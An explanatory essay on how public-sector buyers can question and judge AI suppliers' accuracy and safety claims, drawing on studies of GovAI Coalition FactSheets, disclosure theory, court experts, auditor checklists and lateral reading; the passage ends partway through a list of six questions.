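A trial can test a readiness claim quite well, but it can test a safety claim only when the harm is common enough to appear. Trials also take staff time, and for some products a live trial would expose people to the harm the buyer is worried about. A hospital can reduce that risk by running a tumour-detection program on old scans with known outcomes before letting it influence anyone's treatment.

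### Products that nobody else will check

Supporters of the other positions reply that most products will never have an outside evaluator. METR has six people at one of the world's largest AI companies, but no one will send a team that size to a firm that sells permit chatbots to mid-sized cities. Even for the published models and well-known tests on Reuel and colleagues' website, a second party had rarely reported a score.

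A buyer who rejected every claim that lacked an outside check would reject nearly all the weak claims, but also nearly all the sound ones. If 2% of sound claims had been checked this way, the buyer would wrongly reject the other 98%. The buyer could relax the rule for low-stakes products, but would then need another way to judge them, and a small town may not have the staff to try out every tool it considers.

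The supplier might also answer truthfully that a respected evaluator has tested the large model inside its chatbot. That evaluator probably checked whether the model would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and didn't ask it about decks. The supplier has since added its own instructions and a set of permit documents. Only the supplier's staff can tell the employee what those are and whether anyone has tested the chatbot with them.

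## What developers and suppliers actually answer

Plain questions, requests for documents and method questions all work only if the supplier gives specific answers. The best evidence on whether suppliers do this comes from the AI FactSheet, the GovAI Coalition's questionnaire for suppliers.

The FactSheet grew out of suppliers' reluctance to answer questions. City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* recounts that companies hesitated when the city's digital privacy staff asked about privacy and data use. Staff at other agencies had the same concerns, so about 50 agencies met in November 2023 and formed what became the GovAI Coalition. They published the FactSheet in March 2024. More than 600 public bodies now belong to the coalition, and a supplier that wants to join normally has to fill in the FactSheet.

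The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* covers most of what the city employee would want to know about a permit chatbot. The supplier has to explain what the system is for, what data went into it, how it was tested and when it performs badly. The supplier also has to state the system's "current level of performance", so an answer without a figure is incomplete.

Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 FactSheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025, each with answers to 23 open-ended questions. They also interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers, both with expertise in AI governance, scored the answers using a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit. An answer gets one point if it contains little or no relevant information, two if it is partly informative and three if it is substantive. The two scored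 the answers separately, then discussed and settled their disagreements.

The study used expert readers because procurement staff may lack the training to assess technical claims. If an expert can't find enough evidence in an answer to interpret a claim, a town clerk won't either. The scores measure only how much a supplier disclosed, not how good its product is.

### What the 39 FactSheets contained

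Suppliers did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 got the top mark. To get that mark, a supplier has to describe specific tasks and say which uses are unsuitable or untested, according to TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by a co-author of the study.

On training data, 22 of the 39 got the lowest mark, ten got the middle one and seven got the top one. One supplier wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" but didn't say what they showed. Another cited "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which would fit almost any model. A supplier of a chatbot for residents got the middle mark for saying that it had trained the system on public government webpages, which is more useful but doesn't tell the employee which governments' pages it used.

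The form makes it easy to avoid saying what data a system was trained on, because one box contains four questions: how the supplier trained the system, what data it used, how often it adds more, and whether it obtained everything legally. A company selling software that recognizes objects on city streets replied that it had built its datasets with "proprietary methods", legally and to a standard above industry best practice. It answered the question about legality but didn't say what the data were, and someone checking only for blank boxes would have missed the omission.

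Twenty-one of the 39 FactSheets contained no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. (The paper's overview gives 22 as the number with the lowest mark for evaluation, one more than its detailed count.) No FactSheet got the top mark for performance, which requires describing the method as well as the results. No supplier that reported results had used a public test set, so a city couldn't compare two products on the same questions.

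Some suppliers gave numbers for something other than accuracy. One reported a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time. A police chief or planning director might care about that, but it doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

One supplier disclosed that 79.5% of its office chatbot's answers were correct and addressed the user's question, against a target of 90%. It got only the middle mark because it didn't explain how it had tested this. Another supplier wrote that its chatbot "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and got the lowest mark.

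The study can't show how often AI suppliers in general give non-answers. Even if the 39 FactSheets were a random sample, the true share with the lowest mark on training data could be anywhere from about 41% to 71%. The sample was not random, because these companies had joined a voluntary effort to disclose more. Other suppliers may disclose less, but a supplier may also tell a serious customer things it would not write on a public form.

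### Why suppliers answer this way

The coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, where they may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. Several suppliers therefore treated the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. Some buyers encourage this. A city finance specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues that the technical details didn't matter to their office as long as the system solved the problem.

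Competitors can read the answers too. A version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warns suppliers that their answers may become public. Even an answer sent privately to a city may be released if someone requests it under US public-records laws. "Everything's FOIAed", one supplier said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Another said it would not want to disclose its methods because "that's our edge".

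This excuse justifies some omissions better than others. A rival could copy a supplier's instructions to its model or its way of adjusting the model for permit questions. It would learn much less from a statement that the chatbot got 79.5% of its test questions right, although its sales staff might use the figure in their pitches.

Some suppliers that built on another company's model suggested adding standard options to the form for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". That would at least help readers tell when a supplier can't know an answer and when it has chosen not to give one. A supplier that has never seen GPT's training data can still test its own chatbot on permit questions, so it has less excuse for leaving the performance box empty.

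Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that FactSheets alone can't support a serious assessment of quality. They advise the coalition not to base a planned quality certificate solely on the answers, and recommend that cities add audits, pilots or their own tests. They expect suppliers to disclose more in follow-up conversations. TechBetter suggests that agencies judge an answer by whether it is informative enough to start such a conversation.

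The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the forms contain little information. The support for the advice comes mainly from interviews with people who already took part in the coalition. The researchers did not go back to the 22 suppliers with the lowest mark on training data, ask again and score the new answers. Doing so would show whether conversation produces the missing facts or only friendlier replies that still omit them.

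### What developers could not answer

Developers have left similar gaps when colleagues asked the questions, so competition and publicity can't explain every gap. In 2019 IBM tried out an early kind of FactSheet on its own staff. The City of San José describes its later *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems*, a forerunner of the coalition's form, as "heavily inspired" by IBM's project.

In *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) asked nine IBM developers to document a model they had built. Each developer received a sample with 39 questions and answers and could add or remove questions. The researchers told them to write for strangers who would be choosing a model from a catalogue. In a second round, six of the nine answered ten questions that had come up repeatedly in the first, such as what the model is for, what its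 test data were and when it performs poorly. Each developer answered them in a one-hour session with a researcher.

The developers appreciated the shorter list but still found it difficult and slow to complete. Some had forgotten what they had done. Reconstructing how one data scientist had prepared the training data took several hours over two days, even though the dataset had only 1,000 rows and the data scientist was still there to help. This could be much harder for a supplier whose engineer has left.

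Developers also left out things that seemed obvious to them because they knew the model well. They struggled to say where the model would stop being reliable, and they didn't know whether the reader would be a tester, a regulator or a customer. Several worried about giving away proprietary details, even in this exercise.

Their answers about bias are the most useful warning for a buyer. Most of the developers assumed that bias would not be a problem and wrote that the question did not apply. When the researchers probed further, they sometimes found that bias was possible. Hind and colleagues add that even a developer who knows about bias may think it enough to report that the data contain no protected characteristics, such as race. But a model can still pick up race indirectly from related data, such as postcodes.

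The trial involved a handful of people at one company, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and the researchers don't report how often each problem occurred. Forgetting is probably still a problem, though. Someone who is told "not applicable" can't tell whether the developer checked and found nothing or never looked, and even an honest developer may not have noticed the difference. In either case, it is fair to ask, "How did you check?"

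### When silence should reveal bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of an argument that would make all this less worrying. If a seller with good news will always disclose it, buyers can treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five suppliers sell permit chatbots that answer 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of questions correctly. Buyers know the five scores but not which supplier has which. If nobody publishes, buyers expect 70% from each supplier, so the suppliers with 80% and 90% publish to show that they are better than that. Buyers then expect 60% from the remaining three, so the supplier with 70% publishes too. That lowers the expected score of the last two to 55%, and the supplier with 60% publishes. Buyers can then infer that the last supplier's chatbot scores 50%, even if that supplier publishes nothing.

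The argument holds only if each supplier knows its own score, can publish it at no cost and cannot lie about it. Buyers must also understand the score, notice when it is missing and assume that a missing score is the worst possible.

Suppliers of real products often work under very different conditions. Some have never seen their model's training data, and some of IBM's developers had forgotten what they had done. Publishing answers puts a supplier at a disadvantage if rivals read them. Suppliers can also write "high accuracy" instead of giving a number or leaving the answer blank, and the coalition's reviewers mainly check whether a form is complete, not whether it is accurate. Buyers often have trouble understanding the replies.

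Even a modest drawback to publishing changes the result. Suppose publishing a score helps competitors, so a supplier publishes only if doing so raises buyers' expectations of its chatbot by more than 12 points. The suppliers with 80% and 90% still publish, but the one with 70% now stays silent. Buyers expect 60% from the silent group, so publishing would raise their expectations of its chatbot by only 10 points. A buyer who assumed the worst about silent suppliers would mistake this 70% chatbot for a 50% one.

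Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the argument in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other player, the receiver, or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high guesses. According to the theory, receivers should treat silence as a sign of the lowest number, and senders with any higher number should disclose it.

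Senders tended to disclose high numbers and hide low ones. But receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender stayed silent, and on average they guessed too high, so senders benefited from hiding low numbers. Senders seemed to understand this, since their beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average. Receivers became more sceptical when they were repeatedly told the true number.

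This evidence is indirect, because the receivers were guessing numbers in a game, not buying AI. City staff may do worse, because they get little of the feedback that helped the receivers. They may buy one chatbot every few years, and they seldom find out what the suppliers they rejected were hiding. But they can also ask again or phone another of the supplier's customers, which the receivers could not do.

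### Which large AI companies reply

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, surveys the companies it grades on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) describes the survey as 34 questions about matters on which companies disclose little, such as whistleblower protection, outside testing and internal use of AI. The institute emailed the survey to eight companies on 13 October 2025, with a deadline at the end of the month, and five replied.

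In the fourth and latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, five of nine companies replied. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Company | Replied for the December 2025 edition | Replied for the July 2026 edition | Overall grade, July 2026 |
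|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | No | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| xAI | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | No | F |

The five companies that replied in 2026 also got the five highest scores, which looks like what Grossman and Milgrom would predict. Meta and xAI seem to fit too. Meta began replying and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped replying and fell from fourth to seventh.

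But the grades are not an independent measure of how safe the companies are, because a company could rise in the ranking partly by replying to the survey. Replying is one of the 37 things the institute considers, and a company's answers give the graders more evidence to credit. The scores of the two groups also nearly meet. On a scale that runs to 4.3, Z.ai, the lowest-scoring company that replied, scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, the highest-scoring company that didn't, scored 0.87.

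A company might also ignore the survey because it dislikes the people asking. The institute takes positions on AI policy, and its index factors in whether companies have endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The 2025 edition acknowledges that graders struggle to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. A reporter can accurately write that xAI did not reply in 2026, but would need other evidence to show that it had something to hide.

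### How much a non-answer shows

A buyer can use the FactSheet results to estimate roughly how suspicious to be of a non-answer. Of the 39 suppliers, 22 (56%) gave little or no information about their training data. Nobody knows how many of the 39 products came with weak claims, so for illustration we assume that 30% did. We also assume that every supplier with a weak claim gave a non-answer, which makes non-answers as informative as they can be.

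This example uses ten times as many products, in the same proportions, to avoid fractions. Of the 390 suppliers, 220 give a non-answer. Those 220 include all 117 suppliers with weak claims and 103 whose claims are sound. A non-answer therefore raises the chance that a claim is weak from 30% (117/390) to about 53% (117/220).

That is a real increase, but the chance that a claim is weak after a non-answer is still close to 50%. A city that rejected every supplier that gave a non-answer would reject all 117 with weak claims, but also 103 with sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 38%. Under less generous assumptions, a non-answer would be even less informative. If only 80% of suppliers with weak claims gave one, that chance would be 43%.

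The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 30% of the claims are weak. If only 10% were weak, a non-answer could raise the chance that a claim is weak to at most 18%. If half were weak, a non-answer could raise that chance to at most 89%.

When a supplier that gives no useful answer has about a 53% chance of having a weak claim, it usually makes sense to ask again. A second question helps only if suppliers with sound claims are more likely to answer it than suppliers with weak ones. Suppose that, when the city follows up, 83 of the 103 suppliers with sound claims give specific answers but only 12 of the 117 with weak claims do. Of the 125 suppliers that still give no useful answer, 105 (84%) have weak claims. These numbers are invented, but they show how a second non-answer could justify a decision that the first didn't. If the same share of both groups answered the follow-up,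 the chance would still be 53%.

To get that difference, the employee should remove the innocent reasons for silence. The employee can ask about the supplier's own permit documents and test instead of the underlying model, and give a supplier that has forgotten how it prepared its data a week to find out. The question should also be narrow enough that a paragraph from a brochure won't fit it. Here is how the employee might follow up on four phrases that suppliers used in the study:

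| Phrase from a FactSheet | What is missing | Possible follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| "tens of thousands of images" | What the images show and where they came from | Which cities are in the images, and from which years? |
| "high accuracy" | The test and the score | How many questions did you test, who marked the answers and how many were wrong? |
| "totally depend on the use case" (on when the system performs poorly) | Any known failure | Which kinds of permit question does it get wrong most often? |
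| "mandatory human review process" (on managing bias) | Who does the reviewing and what they look for | Who reviewed the answers last month, and how many did they change? |

A supplier that has never tested its chatbot may admit it at this point. Any claim of 90% accuracy is then weak. The employee can ask the supplier to run a test, or can offer to run one with the city's own questions.

Suppliers that worry about public records may speak more freely on the phone, but then the city has no written record if the answer proves false. To keep a partial record, the employee can ask for the sensitive details on the call and afterwards ask the supplier to confirm only the basic facts by email: the date of the test, the number of questions, who marked the answers and the score. Confirming these doesn't reveal to competitors how the supplier's chatbot works.

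## Whether non-specialists can judge the answers

Suppose the supplier confirms by email that it tested the permit chatbot on 600 questions in May, that two of its own staff marked the answers, and that 540 were right. Few suppliers give that much detail, but the city employee still has to decide whether those facts support the claim that the chatbot is ready for residents.

Only a few studies have examined how non-specialists assess claims about AI, so most of the evidence comes from research on judges who hear scientific witnesses, auditors who question managers, and students who read websites.

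### Good questions, unusable answers

Johnson and colleagues found this difficulty even in cities that already had good questions. The privacy specialist whose department asked for R-squared values wanted someone with technical skill to say how much accuracy was acceptable, and at least two others also wanted clear thresholds. Existing guidance deliberately leaves thresholds to each city because cities differ in how much risk they will accept. That is reasonable, but it can leave a small city without a threshold.

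Like readers of the FactSheets, these employees had trouble comparing products because suppliers had tested their products on different, private datasets. With shared test data, comparing two products should be easier than judging one, since anyone can see that 82% is higher than 74%.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. In one city, ten employees each score suppliers' bids from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then meet to pick three finalists for a demonstration. Having ten scores reduces the effect of one person's careless reading, but it can't make up for knowledge that all ten lack.

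The employees did better with answers about places and conditions. One supplier openly discussed the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of environments where they were less accurate, without anyone having to interpret a statistic. The case favours plain questions, or at least phrasing the method question plainly, as "Where does it go wrong?"

Some employees wanted a third party to vet products for them. Others checked products themselves after buying them. One department had a gunshot detector whose supplier offered neither performance results nor advice on measuring performance, so the staff developed their own measures.

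These interviews show where employees felt lost but don't measure how often they misjudged a claim. The sample also skewed towards large cities, and employees in smaller cities were more likely to feel behind.

### Better emails from a shorter document

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether a shorter document helps people argue about an AI system. They recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the US population in age, sex and race. Each person read about two hypothetical supermarket systems, a checkout that recognizes faces and a car-park camera that reads number plates. They got a full impact assessment report for one system and, for the other, a card that briefly covered the same kinds of information: the purpose, benefits, risks and remedies, the data, and the models' accuracy.

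After reading each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words. Members of the public wrote to the company that used the system, to thank it or ask it to remove the system. The professionals advised an ethics committee. Two of the researchers then scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Quality with report | Quality with card | Time with report | Time with card |
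|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |

Members of the public who used the card outscored AI developers who used the report. Self-reported knowledge of AI made no significant difference to scores. These results are encouraging for people who write documents for buyers, because changing a document is easier than training its readers.

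But the experiment measured whether people wrote better emails, not whether they detected weak claims. To score 5, an email had to be specific to the system, make a clear recommendation and offer varied arguments. A writer could do all that while accepting every statement on the card. Emails in favour of a system averaged 3.01, and emails against it averaged 3.00. If the card had reported 99% accuracy from a worthless test, an email that cited the figure fluently could still have scored well.

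One developer rightly suspected that such a simple card might be missing something. Among the public, 70% preferred the card to the report, compared with 58% in each professional group.

A document's length can also affect trust. Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts longer and shorter versions of a model card. Readers found the longer version harder to understand, but the shorter one slightly reduced their trust in the AI. One risk of asking for documents is therefore that a supplier could gain a little trust by sending a longer one that the buyer understands less well.

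Lower trust isn't necessarily a mistake, because the aim is to match people's trust to what the model can do. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) call this trust calibration in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. To measure it, researchers have to know how good the model is as well as how much people trust it.

It is easier to make people feel that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw AI-written explanations of charts meant to explain a model. When asked whether the explanations had changed their understanding or trust, 80 described gains in one or both. Another 21 described less trust, scepticism or no change in trust. The 18 people who finished the study in under ten minutes showed effects about as large as everyone else's. An employee who asks a chatbot to explain a supplier's reply may also feel better informed, whether or not the supplier's test was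 sound.

Non-specialists may need more than definitions of technical terms. In *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022), ten specialists in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics commented on several kinds of model document. One said that people without training don't necessarily know what to look for or what to ask. Another thought a neatly formatted card with definitions would be of little use unless it explained why each item mattered. These are experts' opinions about lay readers, but they fit what the city employees said. They are a reason to prefer lists with notes on how to judge each answer, like the Australian government's, to lists of questions alone.

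### Judges with a list of method questions

American courts offer the closest parallel to non-specialists asking questions about methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable scientific testimony away from juries. It suggested that they consider five things: whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often the method is wrong, whether the method has standards for its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Many states later adopted similar rules.

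Judges are educated and have a duty to get this right, but few are scientists. When the case returned to a lower court, Judge Alex Kozinski described himself and his colleagues as "largely untrained in science" and no match for the witnesses (cited in *When Law Calls, Does Science Answer?*). Koehler (2019) calls the Supreme Court's advice sensible but vague, and asks how a judge can know whether an error rate is "comfortably low". The privacy specialist had the same problem with R-squared.

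For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges on how they would apply the criteria. Few clearly understood the criteria about the test itself, with only about 4% understanding error rates and about 5% falsifiability, the idea that a scientific theory must be testable in a way that could prove it wrong. Many more clearly understood the criteria that rely on other scientists' opinions, with about 71% understanding peer review and 82% general acceptance. The survey may understate what judges can do in court, because a judge who can't define an error rate in an interview might still recognize a bad one after reading both sides' arguments.

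*The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested judges' decisions more directly. The judges read descriptions of an expert's research, which was either sound or had one of three flaws: a missing control group, a confound (something besides the supposed cause that differed between the groups) or a risk that the researchers' expectations had influenced the results. Some judges also read that a peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

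Overall, 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence. They rejected flawed studies about as often as sound ones, and publication made no difference either. But judges can exclude evidence for reasons unrelated to its quality, so the result doesn't prove that they missed the flaws.

Their ratings of the research were slightly more encouraging. Judges with scientific training rated the well-designed study higher than untrained judges did, and rated the one with a confound lower. But training made no difference to how they rated the study without a control group or the one whose results the researchers' expectations could have influenced. A short course might teach the employee to spot one kind of bad test but not another.

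The *Daubert* criteria still seem to have changed what judges do. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) reports surveys of federal judges from 1991 and 1998. Judges said they had limited or excluded some expert testimony in 25% of the trials they described in 1991 and 41% of those they described in 1998.

Judges mostly relied on older and simpler tests. When they gave reasons for excluding expert testimony in 1998, 47% said it wasn't relevant, 42% said the witness wasn't qualified and 40% said it wouldn't help the jury or judge. Unreliable methods came up in 18% of cases and error rates in less than 2%. The finding supports using plain questions, since asking whether testimony is relevant to the dispute is much like asking whether a developer built its system for this job. It doesn't show whether the judges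 excluded the right testimony.

Asking about method can work well when a claim has no evidence behind it. In *Up to the Courts*, a judge recalls asking a forensic witness for his own error rate and that of his method. The witness said it was zero. When asked how that could be, he said that every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. The judge didn't need statistics to see that convictions don't measure a witness's error rate. If the witness had cited a published rate from a badly designed study, the weakness might have been much harder for the judge to see.

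The employee can ask the same follow-up, "How do you know?", when a supplier reports a suspiciously good figure. This question about method needs almost no preparation, and some answers to it are plainly inadequate.

Experience doesn't remove the problem of judging ordinary-looking error rates. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, describes a survey of 164 judges from 39 states. CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021) reports that judges on average underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, though much less than lay people and lawyers do. Judges with more training reported excluding a larger share of the forensic evidence before them, but stricter judges may have sought out more training.

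An asker's existing beliefs can also affect how they judge the answers. *The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts* examines rulings on scientific witnesses who appeared repeatedly in a series of lawsuits. Even with the witness held constant, the judge's ideology played an important part in the rulings. A city manager who has already promised the council a chatbot may likewise judge the supplier's answers generously.

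Judges have help that the employee lacks. Each side usually has a lawyer, and often an expert, looking for mistakes in the other side's case. Experts' written reports are useful partly because an opponent reads them. Krafka and colleagues found that 83% of judges familiar with such reports said exchanging them led to better-informed questioning of witnesses, and 58% said it helped them decide what to admit. But 44% of the lawyers who received an opponent's report complained that it didn't include all the expert's opinions, and 30% that it didn't give the basis for them.

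A city could create some of this opposition by asking a rival supplier what is wrong with the chatbot's test. The rival would have its own reasons for answering, but the employee could ask the first supplier to respond to the objection. The rival needs a written account of the test to criticize, so this makes the documents more useful than if they were just filed away.

The employee also has an advantage over the judge because the employee already knows the subject of the test, while the judge may hear evidence about a drug one month and a bite mark the next.

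### Equations and brain scans that explain nothing

A technical answer can impress people even when it is irrelevant. Kimmo Eriksson tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012) by asking 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts. He had chosen one abstract at random and added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense in its new context.

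In Eriksson's study, about 62% of participants with degrees in the humanities or social sciences gave the higher rating to the abstract with the equation. Among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, about 46% did, which suggests that the equation didn't help with them. This is one study, and its participants rated abstracts online with nothing at stake, but most of them had more education than a typical buyer would.

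Deena Weisberg and colleagues had found something similar in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They gave 81 people with no training in neuroscience descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Half the explanations also included an irrelevant remark about the brain. Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was from −3 to 3.

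| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The remark about the brain barely changed ratings of the good explanations but made the bad ones seem acceptable. The gap between good and bad shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74. Students on a neuroscience course were also swayed by the remark, even after a term of teaching, but experts were not.

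Later studies have narrowed the finding, which seems to hold better for written neuroscience than for pictures of brains. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013), Robert Michael and colleagues reported ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that an image had little or no effect on how convincing people found a claim. Several teams have replicated Weisberg's result for written neuroscience. Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2024) and found a small overall effect that varied considerably between studies.

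Jargon could make an empty answer to a method question sound like a good one, although nobody in these experiments was judging AI. An employee who asks how a supplier tested its chatbot may get a paragraph about semantic similarity scores and retrieval pipelines that doesn't say who marked the answers. This can happen even if the supplier doesn't intend to mislead anyone, since engineers talk like this to each other.

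Untrained people in Weisberg's study could still partly tell good explanations from bad ones. They rated the good ones higher even with the distracting neuroscience, and they saw the difference best without it. The employee can therefore ask the supplier to explain the test again in words that a resident would understand. If the second explanation doesn't describe a test, the first one probably didn't either.

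### A checklist that made auditors less suspicious

A list has to help its user reach an overall verdict as well as judge each answer, and experiments with auditors are discouraging on this point. Auditors resemble the employee more than most checklist users do, because they question managers who may want to hide something.

In *The efficacy of a red flags questionnaire for assessing the possibility of fraud* (1989), Karen Pincus gave auditors a case in which a company's accounts were either fraudulent or honest. Some auditors worked through a questionnaire about warning signs, such as managers under pressure to meet targets, and others did not. Those with the questionnaire considered a wider and more consistent set of signs. But they judged the risk less accurately than the other auditors in the fraud case, and about as well in the honest case.

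The questionnaire made auditors worse at recognizing fraud and no better at recognizing honesty. A question list can therefore help people cover more issues and still make their final judgment less accurate.

Stephen Asare and Arnold Wright found a similar problem in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting* (2004). In their experiment, 69 auditors studied a case modelled on a real fraud. Auditors who used a standard checklist of risk factors rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. Auditors who started from a standard plan of audit tests designed less effective tests than those who wrote their own. The lower ratings were worse because the case involved fraud, but the experiment can't show how the checklist would have affected judgments of an honest company.

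One possible reason is that reassuring answers dilute alarming ones. If a company shows three of the 40 warning signs on a checklist, the auditor writes "no" 37 times. That may feel like evidence of honesty, even if fraudulent companies also lack most of those 37 signs. These two experiments don't establish that this is the reason.

If it is, an employee with a long list runs the same risk. It would be safer to decide in advance that certain answers, such as having no test, are enough to stop the purchase.

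A tool that helps people weigh the answers may work better than one that only collects them. In *Reliance on Decision Aids* (1997), Martha Eining, Donald Jones and James Loebbecke compared several aids for judging fraud risk. Auditors who worked through the factors with an interactive program distinguished levels of risk better than auditors who used a checklist. This fits the city employees' wish for guidance on what to do with a reply to any kind of question.

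The auditors were professionals, and the lists may have replaced good instincts that a town clerk has never developed. Someone who doesn't know what to ask has less to lose from a checklist and more to gain. The studies therefore give experienced buyers more reason to be wary of checklists than they give new buyers.

### Leaving the page

Like the employee, fact-checkers have to judge sources on subjects they don't know, and they do so many times a day. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with PhDs and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites.

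In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical organizations with similar names and professional-looking pages. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors, with tens of thousands of members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, as did half the historians and a fifth of the students.

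The students mostly stayed on the page they were judging. They checked its layout, references and web address, and whether it carried advertisements, much as common checklists for judging websites advise. The organization that owns a page controls all of these. Fact-checkers spent little time on the page before opening new tabs to find out what others said about the organization. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact-checkers read less of each site and reached better conclusions faster.

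People can learn the habit fairly quickly. In a field study of 499 high-school students by Wineburg and colleagues (*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, 2022), those who had six lessons on evaluating online sources improved more than those who had their usual classes.

For AI, this borrowed evidence favours asking who else has checked the claim. It also suggests that a supplier's documents aren't enough by themselves, because the interested party writes its own model card, just as it writes its own website. The employee could search for the supplier's name with words such as "lawsuit" or "cancelled", read other councils' minutes and phone a city that stopped using the product. A city the supplier didn't recommend is probably a better choice than one of its references.

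A fact-checker could find plenty about two national medical organizations, but a search for a small chatbot company may turn up only its own press releases and trade articles that repeat them.

Wineburg and McGrew also tested whether people could judge the source of a claim. Judging the source is only part of judging an AI claim, because a reputable developer can run a poor test. An employee who reads laterally might correctly conclude that the company behind a model is serious and still not know how well the model answers permit questions.

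### Why surgical checklists are a poor comparison

Supporters of short lists sometimes point to surgery, where a one-page list appeared to save lives. In the best-known trial, which Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), eight hospitals in eight cities introduced a 19-item list. Its questions included whether the team had confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate among surgical patients fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

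The results have not been as good everywhere. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists, deaths within 30 days fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance (Urbach and colleagues, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014). Even the original results would be weak evidence about using checklists to question a supplier.

A surgical checklist mostly catches things that competent people know how to do and sometimes forget. Everyone in an operating theatre wants the patient to survive, so a nurse who asks whether the surgeon has marked the correct knee doesn't have to wonder whether the surgeon gains from a false answer. The nurse can also look at the knee. If something is missing, the team can fix it before the operation starts.

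A reminder doesn't solve the problems of judging a supplier's answers. The supplier wants to make a sale and may have rehearsed what to say, and the employee can't inspect its test during the conversation. Even if the supplier answers honestly, the employee may not be able to tell whether the test was good enough.

The city interviews described a team that bought a chatbot without discussing wrong answers with its seller. Anyone could have asked about them, and a short question list would probably have prompted the team to do so. This is good evidence for including a question about errors, but it doesn't show that the team would have judged the reply correctly.

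The comparison with surgery is more useful after the city has bought the chatbot, because the city and the supplier then share more of an interest in keeping it accurate. When the council changes its rules on decks, somebody has to replace the old page, try ten deck questions and confirm that the chatbot no longer gives the old answer. The clerk and the supplier's engineer can do this together, and either can see on the screen whether the update worked.

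## Trying the questions on claims whose outcome is known

A question list could still be worth using if it helps buyers spot claims that later fail, even though suppliers often answer vaguely and buyers often misjudge the answers. One way to test this is to apply the same questions to old claims whose outcomes are now known.

The list has to stay fixed, or the asker can pick whichever question suits the case. These six questions draw on all four positions:

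1. **Purpose:** What did the developer build the system to do, and is that the job in hand?
2. **Data:** Whose records went into it, and who is missing?
3. **Harm:** Which error would matter most, and who would notice it?
4. **Document:** What record supports the claim, and does it cover this version?
5. **Test:** How did the developer test the claim, and could that test support it?
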